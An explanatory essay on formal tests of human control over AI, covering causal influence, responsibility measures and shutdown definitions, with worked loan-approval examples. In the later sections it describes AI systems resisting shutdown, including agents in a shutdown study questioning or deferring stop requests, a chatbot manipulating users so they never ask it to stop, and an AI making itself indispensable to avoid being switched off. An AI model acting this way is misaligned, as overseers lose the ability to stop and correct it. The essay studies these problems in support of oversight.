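# Formal measures of causal influence and empowerment as tests of human control over AI

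## Formal authority, effective influence and the tools for telling them apart

Formal measures of human control quantify how much a person's choices affect, or could affect, the outcomes an automated system produces. Researchers have built them from causal models, game theory and information theory, and usually apply them to arrangements in which an AI system does most of the work and a person keeps the right to decide.

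Suppose an AI system proposes decisions on loan applications and an employee must approve each one before it takes effect. The employee has formal authority, which is the recognised right to make or veto a decision, whether or not using that right has any effect. Effective influence is the difference her choices make, or could make, to outcomes. Her job description would give her the same formal authority even if her reject button did nothing, if a manager reinstated every loan she turned down, or if the button worked but the AI wrote the only summary she had time to read and she approved whatever it favoured.

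Economists studied the gap between formal authority and effective influence in firms long before it became a question about AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal learns what the candidate projects are worth with probability E, and her subordinate learns it with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make that better for her than choosing blind. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. Suppose she is overloaded, so that E is 0.1, while e is 0.9. She then chooses the project herself in 10% of cases, approves the subordinate's proposal in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and no project goes ahead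 in the remaining 9%. She could have overruled the subordinate every time, and nobody in the model cheats or disobeys.

Something similar happens with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes, so they are able to refuse. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Each tester was shown one plainly dangerous command partway through the session, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because the testers were working in a test environment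 rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify handing approvals to an automatic check. Still, about six in seven testers let through a dangerous command that they had full power to veto.

### Why anyone wants a measure

The larger worry is that the same thing could happen to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI replaces that labour and thought, the systems no longer depend on people, and deliberate steering loses much of its force. The paper compares this to rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue and so have less need of their citizens' taxes or consent. In the state it describes, elections and oversight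 boards continue, but politicians, who still nominally decide, turn to AI systems for advice on what to legislate, how to write it and what the law already is. People gradually lose influence without any seizure of power or formal change in who may decide what.

This is a forecast, and people dispute it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, criticises the mechanisms in such gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. But the case for a measure does not depend on the forecast being right. People who disagree about whether human influence is eroding need a way to find out, and Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario calls for estimating the degree of disempowerment, among other things. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, add that recognising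 an AI system that is amassing power requires the ability to measure power.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three senses of "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, including the ability to find food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales adds in a footnote that AI systems might also affect civilisation indirectly by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. He does not call this disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues. Measures of influence are closest to disenfranchisement, though on a far smaller scale. Most of them score one person facing one system, so a good score for one loan officer is no evidence about humanity's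 influence over its future.

### What a checkable test needs

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. It recommends replacing nominal human-in-the-loop claims with explicit tests of reviewing power.

Effective influence needs an exact definition. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions for the role. The paper rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a setting in which the human's actions have no effect by default. This analysis seems right, and it already distinguishes the loan officer with the dead button, who lacks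 causal power, from the one with the slanted summary, who lacks knowledge. But the paper's definition of causal power requires a "sufficient" causal connection to the "relevant" aspect of the world, and two auditors could interpret those words differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same office. With a formula, they would at least have to disagree about something specific.

A test of human control needs inputs that an auditor can obtain. The auditor can usually get a log of what the AI proposed, what the person chose and what happened. But influence depends partly on what would have happened had the person chosen otherwise, which no log records. To estimate that, the auditor must either run an experiment or assume a model of the system and defend that model.

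The score must also be hard to raise without giving people real influence. Most everyday indicators fail this condition. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes how regulation that excludes systems with a human role creates an incentive to say a system has a "human in the loop" without being more specific. Counting approvals fails too, because a firm can double the count by asking for permission twice as often. Frequent requests may also make the reviewer's formal authority less effective. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

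### Causal models and interventions

A causal model, or structural causal model, is a set of variables with equations that state how each variable depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat's position (1 if on the grill, 0 if not). With the gas on high (3), the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

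An intervention, written do(X=x) in Judea Pearl's notation, sets one variable from outside and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. In the model, "flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changes travel only from causes to effects.

Setting a variable can give a very different probability from observing it. Another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* concerns Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency. The deficiency makes her likely to eat bananas and likely to get migraines, but the bananas do her no harm. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If she decides to eat one regardless of her condition, written do(banana = 1),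 the probability is 0.26, the same as if she decides not to. The observed correlation comes entirely from the deficiency, so avoiding bananas would not prevent her migraines.

Approvals can mislead in the same way. Let O be the outcome of a loan application, 1 if the bank grants it and 0 if it refuses. Let H be the outcome the employee chooses, and W the outcome the AI's proposal aims at. She approves the proposal when H = W and rejects it otherwise. Suppose the log shows that H and O matched in all of a thousand cases. Her choice may decide the outcome, so that O = H, or the button may do nothing, so that O = W and she has gone along with the AI every time. Reading the log more closely won't settle which is true, but if she rejects a few proposals on purpose, H will differ from W and the auditor can see which one O matches.

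In the dangerous-command experiment, the research vendor also intervened, but on a different variable. It set the content of the prompt and let the testers respond as they normally would. The resulting 13.6% is therefore much more informative than the 97% approval rate, which comes from observation alone and mixes careless approvals with good ones.

### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the measures come out in bits. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable, and for a variable X whose values have probabilities p it is

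Ent(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

(Entropy is usually written H, but here H already stands for the human's choice.) A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits. A coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. When the options are possible but not equally likely, the entropy is above zero but below the value for equal odds. If a reviewer approves 97% of proposals and rejects 3%, her choice has an entropy of about 0.19 bits.

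Conditional entropy, Ent(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other, or in the terms of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the entropy beforehand minus the uncertainty that is left:

I(X; Y) = Ent(X) − Ent(X | Y)

Suppose H is a fair coin flip and the bank always does what the employee chooses. O has 1 bit of entropy before her choice is known and none afterwards, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the bank ignores her and flips its own fair coin, knowing H leaves the full bit of uncertainty about O, and the mutual information is 0. If the bank carries out her choice nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

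Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that H carries as much information about O as O does about H. It therefore cannot show which of the two affects the other, or whether either does. For example, Cheryl's bananas carry information about her migraines without causing any. To measure influence, one has to combine mutual information with a causal model and work out how much O varies with H when something outside the system sets H.

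The measurement also depends on which pattern of choices is used. The reviewer who approves 97% of proposals can pass on at most 0.19 bits with each decision, because a choice cannot carry more information than its entropy. If her button works every time, she could send a full bit per decision by approving and rejecting equally often. Engineers call this maximum over all possible patterns of choice the channel capacity. It measures how much influence the arrangement allows her, which can be far more than she actually exercises.

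### Looking back and looking forward

Backward-looking measures are used to determine who brought about a past event, which is what a court or an accident investigator needs. One example is counterfactual dependence, which tests whether the outcome would have been different had the choice been different. Forward-looking measures assess what a person could still bring about from the present situation, which matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy a system. Empowerment belongs to this second group and is defined as the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to future states.

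The answers can differ. An employee who made the decisive choice yesterday may have lost access to the system this morning. Another employee may have let a hundred bad loans through without reading them and still be able to stop the next one.

The questions also require different evidence. To look forward, one sets H in the model and computes the probabilities of O. To look back, the procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first uses what actually happened to update the probabilities of all the background conditions, then replaces the equation for the choice and recomputes the outcome. That first step can require information that a forward-looking prediction does not. In the encyclopedia's example, lung cancer strikes 11% of people exposed to asbestos and 6% of people who were not. Ted was exposed and has cancer. The two percentages are all that a forward-looking prediction requires,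 but even when they are known exactly, the probability that someone like Ted would have escaped cancer without the exposure could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.

### Six cases

Measures are easiest to compare when applied to the same examples. The six approval systems below are hypothetical, and each is as small as it can be while still posing a distinct problem. H, O and W mean the same as in the loan office example, and each is 0 or 1. W is always equally likely to be either, and so is H when the person chooses independently.

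| Case | How the person chooses | How the outcome comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Working gate | H is independent of W | O = H |
| Inert button | H is independent of W | O = W |
| Steered approval | The AI's briefing makes H = W | O = H |
| Standby override | H is independent of W | An override V fires only if H differs from W. O = H when V is off, and O = W when it fires |
| Trivial options | The person picks one of 8 report layouts | O = W |
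| Informed agreement | Person and AI each read the same facts correctly, so H = W | O = H |

Most people picture the working gate when they hear that a human approves every decision, and any reasonable measure should give it a good score. The inert button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. With trivial options, the person's choice among eight layouts carries 3 bits if all are equally likely, but it has no effect on the loan.

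The standby override is a stranger case. The outcome is W on every run, whatever the person does, but when she chooses W herself, the override never fires and her own choice produces the result. People's intuitions differ about whether she was in control on such a run, and the measures also give different results.

Steered approval matches a concern in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their judgment. Logs can't distinguish it from informed agreement, because H, W and O are equal on every run in both cases. Setting H by hand doesn't distinguish them either, because it changes the outcome in both. Intervening on W does distinguish them. Suppose the facts favour granting a loan, but an auditor makes the AI propose a refusal, which is do(W=0). Under steered approval, the briefing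 now argues for refusal and the employee goes along with it, so the loan is refused. Under informed agreement, she reads the file, sees that the proposal is wrong, and grants the loan.

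## Counterfactual dependence on the person's choice

A natural way to check whether a person's choice mattered is to ask what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) finds the idea in Hume's work from 1748 and describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

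In a causal model, this test applies to one run at a time. If the employee chose H = h and the outcome was O = o, the outcome depends counterfactually on her choice if setting H to some other value, with background conditions unchanged, would have produced a different outcome. When she approves a loan at the working gate, do(H=0) turns the grant into a refusal, so the grant depends on her approval. If her button is inert, do(H=0) leaves the outcome unchanged, so the outcome does not depend on her choice.

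An auditor usually wants to know about the whole arrangement rather than one loan. The average causal effect is the change in the outcome's probability when somebody sets H to 1 instead of 0:

P(O=1 | do(H=1)) − P(O=1 | do(H=0))

| Case | Chance of a grant under do(H=1) | Chance of a grant under do(H=0) | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working gate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inert button | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
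| Steered approval | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standby override | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trivial options | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Informed agreement | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(With trivial options, any two of the eight layouts can stand in for 1 and 0.) The outcome depends on her choice on every run in the cases that score 1, and on no run in the cases that score 0.

Steered approval scores just as well on this test as the working gate does, because do(H=0) replaces the equation that made her follow the briefing. The test measures the effects of her choice but not its causes, so distinguishing steered approval from informed agreement requires intervening on W.

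The average and the single-run test can also disagree. Suppose the bank's software carries out her choice on a random half of the loans and does the opposite on the rest. Every outcome depends on her choice, since pressing the other button would always have reversed it. But the chance of a grant is one half whatever she presses, so the average causal effect is 0. The average seems the better guide here, because she affects every loan but can't make the result she wants more likely.

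### Overdetermination and preemption

One of the but-for test's two well-known failures is overdetermination, where more causes are present than the outcome needs. If eleven people vote and the result is 11–0, no single vote passes the test, because changing one would still leave a 10–1 win. Yet it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. Halpern's other example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, although either alone would have been enough.

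Averaging each voter's effect over the possible votes largely fixes the problem that no single voter can change a unanimous result. If the other ten people vote by flipping fair coins, they split 5–5 in 252 of the 1,024 possible combinations, and the eleventh vote then decides the result. Each voter's average causal effect is therefore about 0.25.

Preemption is a harder case for the but-for test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would still have broken if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw fails the test. Billy's throw fails it too. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

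### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that handles both failures. It keeps the but-for question but allows one to ask it under changed circumstances, called contingencies. In the 2005 version, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2.** One can divide the variables into a causal path, which includes X, and side variables, so that (a) under some setting of the side variables, changing X prevents the outcome, and (b) if X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs when any of the side variables take that setting and any of the path variables return to their actual values.
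- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of the fire.

To apply this to the rocks, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

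Suzy's throw satisfies AC1 because she threw and the bottle broke. For AC2, we use Billy's throw as the side variable and set it to 0. The bottle then breaks if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't, which satisfies (a). If she throws, the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws, and returning SH and BH to their actual values makes no difference, which satisfies (b). AC3 holds because her throw is a single event.

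The same argument fails for Billy. If Suzy's throw is set to 0, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw, so (a) holds. But (b) requires the bottle to break even when BH is reset to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't break if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit. No other division of the variables satisfies both conditions for Billy.

The verdict depends on including SH and BH in the model. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy play identical roles, and both come out as causes. Halpern compares this to a murder trial, where a prosecutor trying to show that A's shot, not B's, was fatal points to the side on which the bullet entered. An audit of an approval system likewise needs a log of which mechanism produced each outcome. Without one, the definition cannot distinguish the employee's decision from a backup that would have given the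 same result.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies AC2 by allowing side variables to be frozen only at their actual values. Part (b) then holds automatically, so the definition no longer needs it. Suzy's throw is a cause because, with BH frozen at 0, the bottle survives if she doesn't throw. No choice of frozen variables makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause.

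The change has a drawback in cases of overdetermination. In the 11–0 vote, each vote is a cause under the 2005 version. Under the modified definition, any six of the votes together are a cause, because six must change to reverse the result, and a single vote is only part of a cause. Halpern sees merit in both answers. Under the older versions, the lightning and the match are each a cause of the fire, while the new one distinguishes a fire that needed both from a fire that needed only one. Neither version measures how much each vote contributed, so the degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), is meant to do that.

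### The intervener who never acts

In a 1969 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man named Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones will decide against the action, he will make Jones do it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as if Black had not been there, even though Jones could not have done otherwise. He intended this as a counterexample to the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided.

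The standby override has nearly the same structure. Suppose the employee approves a loan that the AI also favours, so the override V stays off. Had she refused, V would have fired and the bank would have granted the loan anyway, so her approval fails the but-for test. Halpern's modified definition, however, allows V to be frozen at "off". With V frozen, do(H=0) produces a refusal, so her approval was a cause. When she disagrees with the AI, V fires, and her decision makes no difference whichever variables are frozen. Under this definition, she is therefore a cause of the outcome exactly when she agrees with the AI.

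In Frankfurt's case, Black would change Jones's decision, while the standby override leaves the employee's decision alone and cancels its effect. Critics of Frankfurt have objected that Black needs a reliable early sign of what Jones will decide, which seems to assume that the decision is already settled. The override is a cleaner example because it responds after the employee has pressed the button, so it needs no such sign.

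Still, the verdict that she was a cause depends on which variables the model includes. If an auditor leaves out V, the equations reduce to O = W, as for the inert button, and she is no longer a cause of anything. Halpern discusses a similar example in which a railway engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if the model has a single variable for the track, but it is if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", because one can then freeze "went left" at 0.

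To avoid such results, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are and ignore contingencies less normal than what actually happened. A train that stays off the left-hand track when the switch points left is abnormal, so the flip stops being a cause. The employee also stops being a cause, because counting her as one relies on a situation in which she disagrees with the AI and a working override fails to fire. In the 2005 version, this filter need not disqualify Suzy, because it is not very abnormal for Billy not to throw. The filter is more of a problem for her in the 2015 version, which relies on Billy's accurate throw missing an intact bottle.

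Halpern acknowledges that a modeller can make any claim of causation false by choosing how to rank situations by normality. This freedom matters more in an audit than in a philosophy paper, because the company that built the system may also supply the model.

### Actual history or available alternatives

The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition give different results for the standby override because they measure different things. Should a test of control depend on what actually happened or on what the person could have brought about?

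The case for judging control by actual history begins with Frankfurt's intuition that if the override stayed off during a run, it contributed nothing, and removing it would have changed nothing. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore distinguish guidance control, which a person has when the action comes from her own suitable decision-making, from regulative control, which also requires the power to bring about something else. A learner driver who steers right has guidance control of the car, even if her instructor would otherwise have used a second set of controls to turn it right. Sterz and colleagues make a similar distinction for human overseers, who can have self-control without causal power.

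On a simple test of alternatives, nobody on the unanimous committee had any influence. History also seems to give a better answer than that test, but the average causal effect already handles the case because each voter would have been decisive on some other run. The employee facing the override would not have been decisive on any run.

The case for considering alternatives is that people want a human in the loop mainly for the occasions when the AI is wrong. A competent reviewer disagrees on those occasions, and the standby override removes her influence whenever she does. Worse, a score based on actual history would rise as she agreed more often. If she agreed to 97% of the AI's proposals, she would count as a cause of 97% of the outcomes even though she could not prevent any of them.

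A defender of history can reply that alternatives are no use to someone who never takes them. Under steered approval, the employee could refuse any loan, but the briefing ensures that she refuses only when the AI wants her to. This is a good objection to the claim that available alternatives are sufficient for control, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. Another reply is that the override might come from a senior colleague who reverses the employee's decisions. She would then have no alternatives, but people would still be in control. That is true, and the auditor can allow for it by intervening on the colleague's choice as well.

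A test of control should therefore give priority to what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. What actually happened matters more when assigning responsibility for a decision. An employee who knowingly approved a fraudulent loan can hardly excuse herself by pointing to an override that would have approved it if she had refused, but was never triggered.

### Obedience, vigilance and shutdown

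Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, apply this kind of counterfactual reasoning to whether people can switch an AI system off. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could shape the conversation so that the person never wants to stop, or open a new chat window after being asked to stop.

In their model, the AI acts first, the human then decides whether to request shutdown, the AI responds, and the result affects the human's utility U. A request is H = 0 and shutdown is S = 0. Obedience requires that

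P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1

In other words, if somebody intervenes to set the human's decision to "stop", the system certainly stops. Without the intervention, the condition would require only that the system never ignores a request the human actually makes, and a chatbot could meet it by ensuring that she never makes one.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests something close to this intervention by sending shutdown requests to AI agents in the middle of their tasks. Doubts about the request made up 7.8% of the agents' stated reasons for not stopping on one set of coding tasks and 38.6% on another. When the request cited a production incident, agents that kept going usually questioned whether it was genuine. When it announced a scheduled shutdown, they usually put the task first. In one case, Kimi verified the request and still put off stopping because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". The formula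 treats do(H=0) as a single event, but in practice a person can ask for a shutdown in many ways, and an auditor who tries only one may get a misleading probability. Some of the suspicion may also be desirable, since an outsider could easily disable a system that stopped for anyone claiming authority.

Obeying shutdown requests helps little if the human never sees a reason to make one, so Carey and Everitt add vigilance. A human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, stopping the AI has higher expected utility than letting it continue. She may also request shutdown when it isn't necessary. A policy is shutdown instructable if the AI obeys, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would have an expected utility of at least 0, a neutral level.

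Shutdown instructability guarantees that the policy is beneficial, meaning that its expected utility is at least 0. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does. When she doesn't ask, continuing is at least as good as stopping. People therefore do at least as well as they would under immediate shutdown, and caution requires immediate shutdown to have an expected utility of at least 0.

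A system can also be beneficial without obeying anyone. Shutdown alignment requires that the AI shut down whenever stopping would be better for the human, given the information available to her, whether or not she asks. Together with caution, this also guarantees an expected utility of at least 0. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but a shutdown-aligned policy need not be obedient. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down exactly when that is better for her.

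Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction differ when the user changes her mind. Non-obstruction requires that people do at least as well as under immediate shutdown even if their values, and the way they act on them, were to change. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that preserves vigilance. Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee that people would still do as well as under shutdown after a change in values. If the user comes to value simply having her instructions followed, the chatbot that reverses them gives her a utility of −1, while shutting it down would give her 0. Frankfurt's case illustrates the same distinction between whether things actually go well, which shutdown alignment concerns, and what would happen if she wanted something else, which non-obstruction concerns.

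### The indispensable agent

An AI can obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making shutdown too harmful. Suppose a bank lets an AI take over lending until nobody on the staff can process an application. The AI has started making poor loans, which leaves people at −5 on a welfare scale. Shutting it down would halt lending altogether and leave them at −20. A vigilant manager doesn't ask it to stop, because −5 is better than −20. The AI is obedient, since it would stop if she asked. It may also be non-obstructive, which only requires the outcome to be at least as good as under shutdown. Her request also has the maximum average causal effect on whether the AI runs.

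Caution is the only condition that fails, because shutdown would leave people below 0. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem for organisations, which may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Every test based on dependence has this serious gap, because it establishes that a choice would change the outcome but leaves out the harm the change would do.

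Caution fills this gap only if somebody sets the neutral level sensibly. The lending system fails, as it should, if 0 represents how things stood before the bank adopted the AI, but every system passes if 0 represents whatever would follow a shutdown today. An auditor can estimate obedience by experiment, but vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the human, so an auditor cannot check them without taking a view on people's interests. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and add that if designers already knew the human's utility function, they could simply build a system to maximise it.

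Their definition also allows some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would have no need to stop it as long as letting it continue was still better overall.

### Later work on the definitions

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker standard, under which an agent must eventually reach a state that counts as shutdown and that it cannot leave. The paper acknowledges that such an agent may resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to switch it off, as long as it shuts down later. This standard may be easier to study, but an agent could meet it without stopping when someone needs it to.

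*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) ties the requirement to particular circumstances. It also drops an older rule that agents must not cause shutdown requests, since people may want an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Carey and Everitt's definition also supports dropping that rule, because an AI that must ensure the human is vigilant will sometimes need to tell them that something is wrong.

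*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is the most direct extension. "Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown, and Carey and Everitt present shutdown instructability as a variant of corrigibility. Nayebi gives an AI five objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. They are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. In a one-round model, the AI's best policy is always to wait for the human's decision, which satisfies obedience. Nayebi then uses Carey and Everitt's result to show that the human benefits on average.

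Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent in general. An AI can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off, or help them while ignoring the off switch. Another theorem, which covers many rounds and imperfectly learned objectives, bounds the probability that the AI acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The theorem also guarantees a benefit, but this guarantee is vacuous unless the task utility, even in the worst safe history, is at least as large as the most a single step can yield.

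The proofs of benefit also assume that the person is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the AI to make the person vigilant. Assuming vigilance demands a lot of the person who controls the switch, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that many people would not be vigilant enough.

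## Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, every vote in an 11–0 election is a cause of the victory, and so is each of the six winning votes in a 6–5 election. Yet each winning vote seems to have mattered more in the close election. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number.

The degree of responsibility of a choice for an outcome is 0 if the choice did not cause the outcome. Otherwise it is

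1/(k+1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the choice. These changes must meet condition AC2 of the causal definition. A variable held at its actual value does not count towards k, which matters a great deal for the standby override.

After an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch sides before the count is 6–5 and a single winning vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, nobody else has to switch, so each of the six winning voters scores 1 and the five losers score 0. In a 1,001–0 vote, everyone scores 1/501. The scores add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of the result.

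Chockler and Halpern also use the score to measure fault tolerance, because a system is fragile if it depends heavily on any one component. This is a problem for treating a high score as evidence of human control. Suppose three reviewers check a dangerous command, any one of them can block it, and all three do. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the block, whereas a single reviewer would have scored 1. Having three reviewers gives people more reliable control, because the command is still blocked if two of them miss the danger, but each reviewer's score is lower.

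### The six cases when person and AI agree

Suppose the AI favours a loan, the employee approves it and the bank grants it, so that H, W and O are all 1. The table gives the degree of responsibility of her choice for the grant, and that of the AI's proposal. (With trivial options, her choice is a report layout.)

| Case | Person | AI | What happens to the grant if she chooses differently |
|---|---|---|---|
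| Working gate | 1 | 0 | It becomes a refusal |
| Inert button | 0 | 1 | Nothing, whatever else one changes |
| Steered approval | 1 | 1 | It becomes a refusal |
| Standby override | 1 | 1 | Nothing, unless one holds the override off |
| Trivial options | 0 | 1 | Nothing, whatever else one changes |
| Informed agreement | 1 | 0 | It becomes a refusal |

The standby override takes a few steps:

1. She chose the outcome the AI wanted, so the override V stayed off (V = 0) and O = H = 1.
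2. Under do(H=0), her choice differs from the AI's. V fires, and O = W = 1. The grant does not depend on her choice so far.
3. Now hold V at 0 and apply do(H=0) again. With the override off, O = H = 0, so the grant does depend on her choice.
4. If H goes back to 1 while V stays at 0, the bank grants the loan, as AC2 requires.
5. V was 0 in the actual run, so holding it there changes nothing. Therefore k = 0, and her degree of responsibility is 1/(0+1) = 1.

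With the inert button, the equation O = W does not contain H, so holding other variables fixed cannot make her choice matter, and she scores 0. Yet in both systems the outcome equals W on every run, whatever she does. The measure depends on the mechanism in the model, and it can give the highest possible score to a person who could not have changed the result.

Chockler and Halpern accept the same step for Suzy's throw, which scores 1 if we hold Billy's rock at "did not hit". If we rule out that situation as unreasonable, we have to suppose that Billy did not throw, which changes what actually happened, and Suzy's score falls to 1/2. The same restriction lowers the employee's score from 1 to 0, because O equals W for every combination of choices once V has to obey its own equation.

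Unlike the person's score, the AI's score distinguishes steered approval from informed agreement, because the AI's score depends on what happens when W changes. But steered approval and the standby override have the same pair of scores, even though the employee could have stopped the loan in only one of these cases.

### What the person knew

A choice can cause harm that the person had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting:

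degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. All ten fire, and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of holding the live rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks could have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0.

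The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. Suppose a loan employee who can refuse an application reads a reassuring summary of the applicant's file and puts the chance of a default at 2%. She approves the loan, and the applicant defaults. Her approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss, since the bank would have lost nothing had she refused, but her degree of blame is 0.02 by her own estimate. If a careful reader of the full file would have put the chance of a default at 60%, her degree of blame by that estimate is 0.6. Chockler and Halpern make this point with a doctor who never learned of a drug's well-documented side effects. They note that legal theories differ on whether to use what the person believed, what she should have believed, or what she believes after the event.

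Under steered approval, the AI supplies most of what she believes, so a slanted briefing can lower her blame almost to 0 while leaving her responsibility at 1. That seems a fair judgment of her, and an auditor can use the gap between the two numbers as a sign that someone is making decisions without knowing what is at stake.

### Comparing probabilities and costs

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take a different approach, which does not count changes at all. They compare the probability of an outcome φ under the act a that the person chose with its probability under an alternative a′:

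δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

When there are two options and the probabilities used are the true ones, δ is the average causal effect of the chosen act, with negative values set to 0. The standby override therefore scores 0, whether or not the employee knows which outcome the AI favours.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case. Suzy throws her rock, while Billy waits and will throw only if she doesn't. Her throw is an actual cause of the bottle breaking because, if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have broken without it. But if she knows about Billy, the formula gives her a blameworthiness of 0, since the bottle would have broken anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want to use both actual causation and blameworthiness, along with a definition of intention, to define moral responsibility. For a test of control, the probability difference used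 to calculate blameworthiness is clearly better than actual causation.

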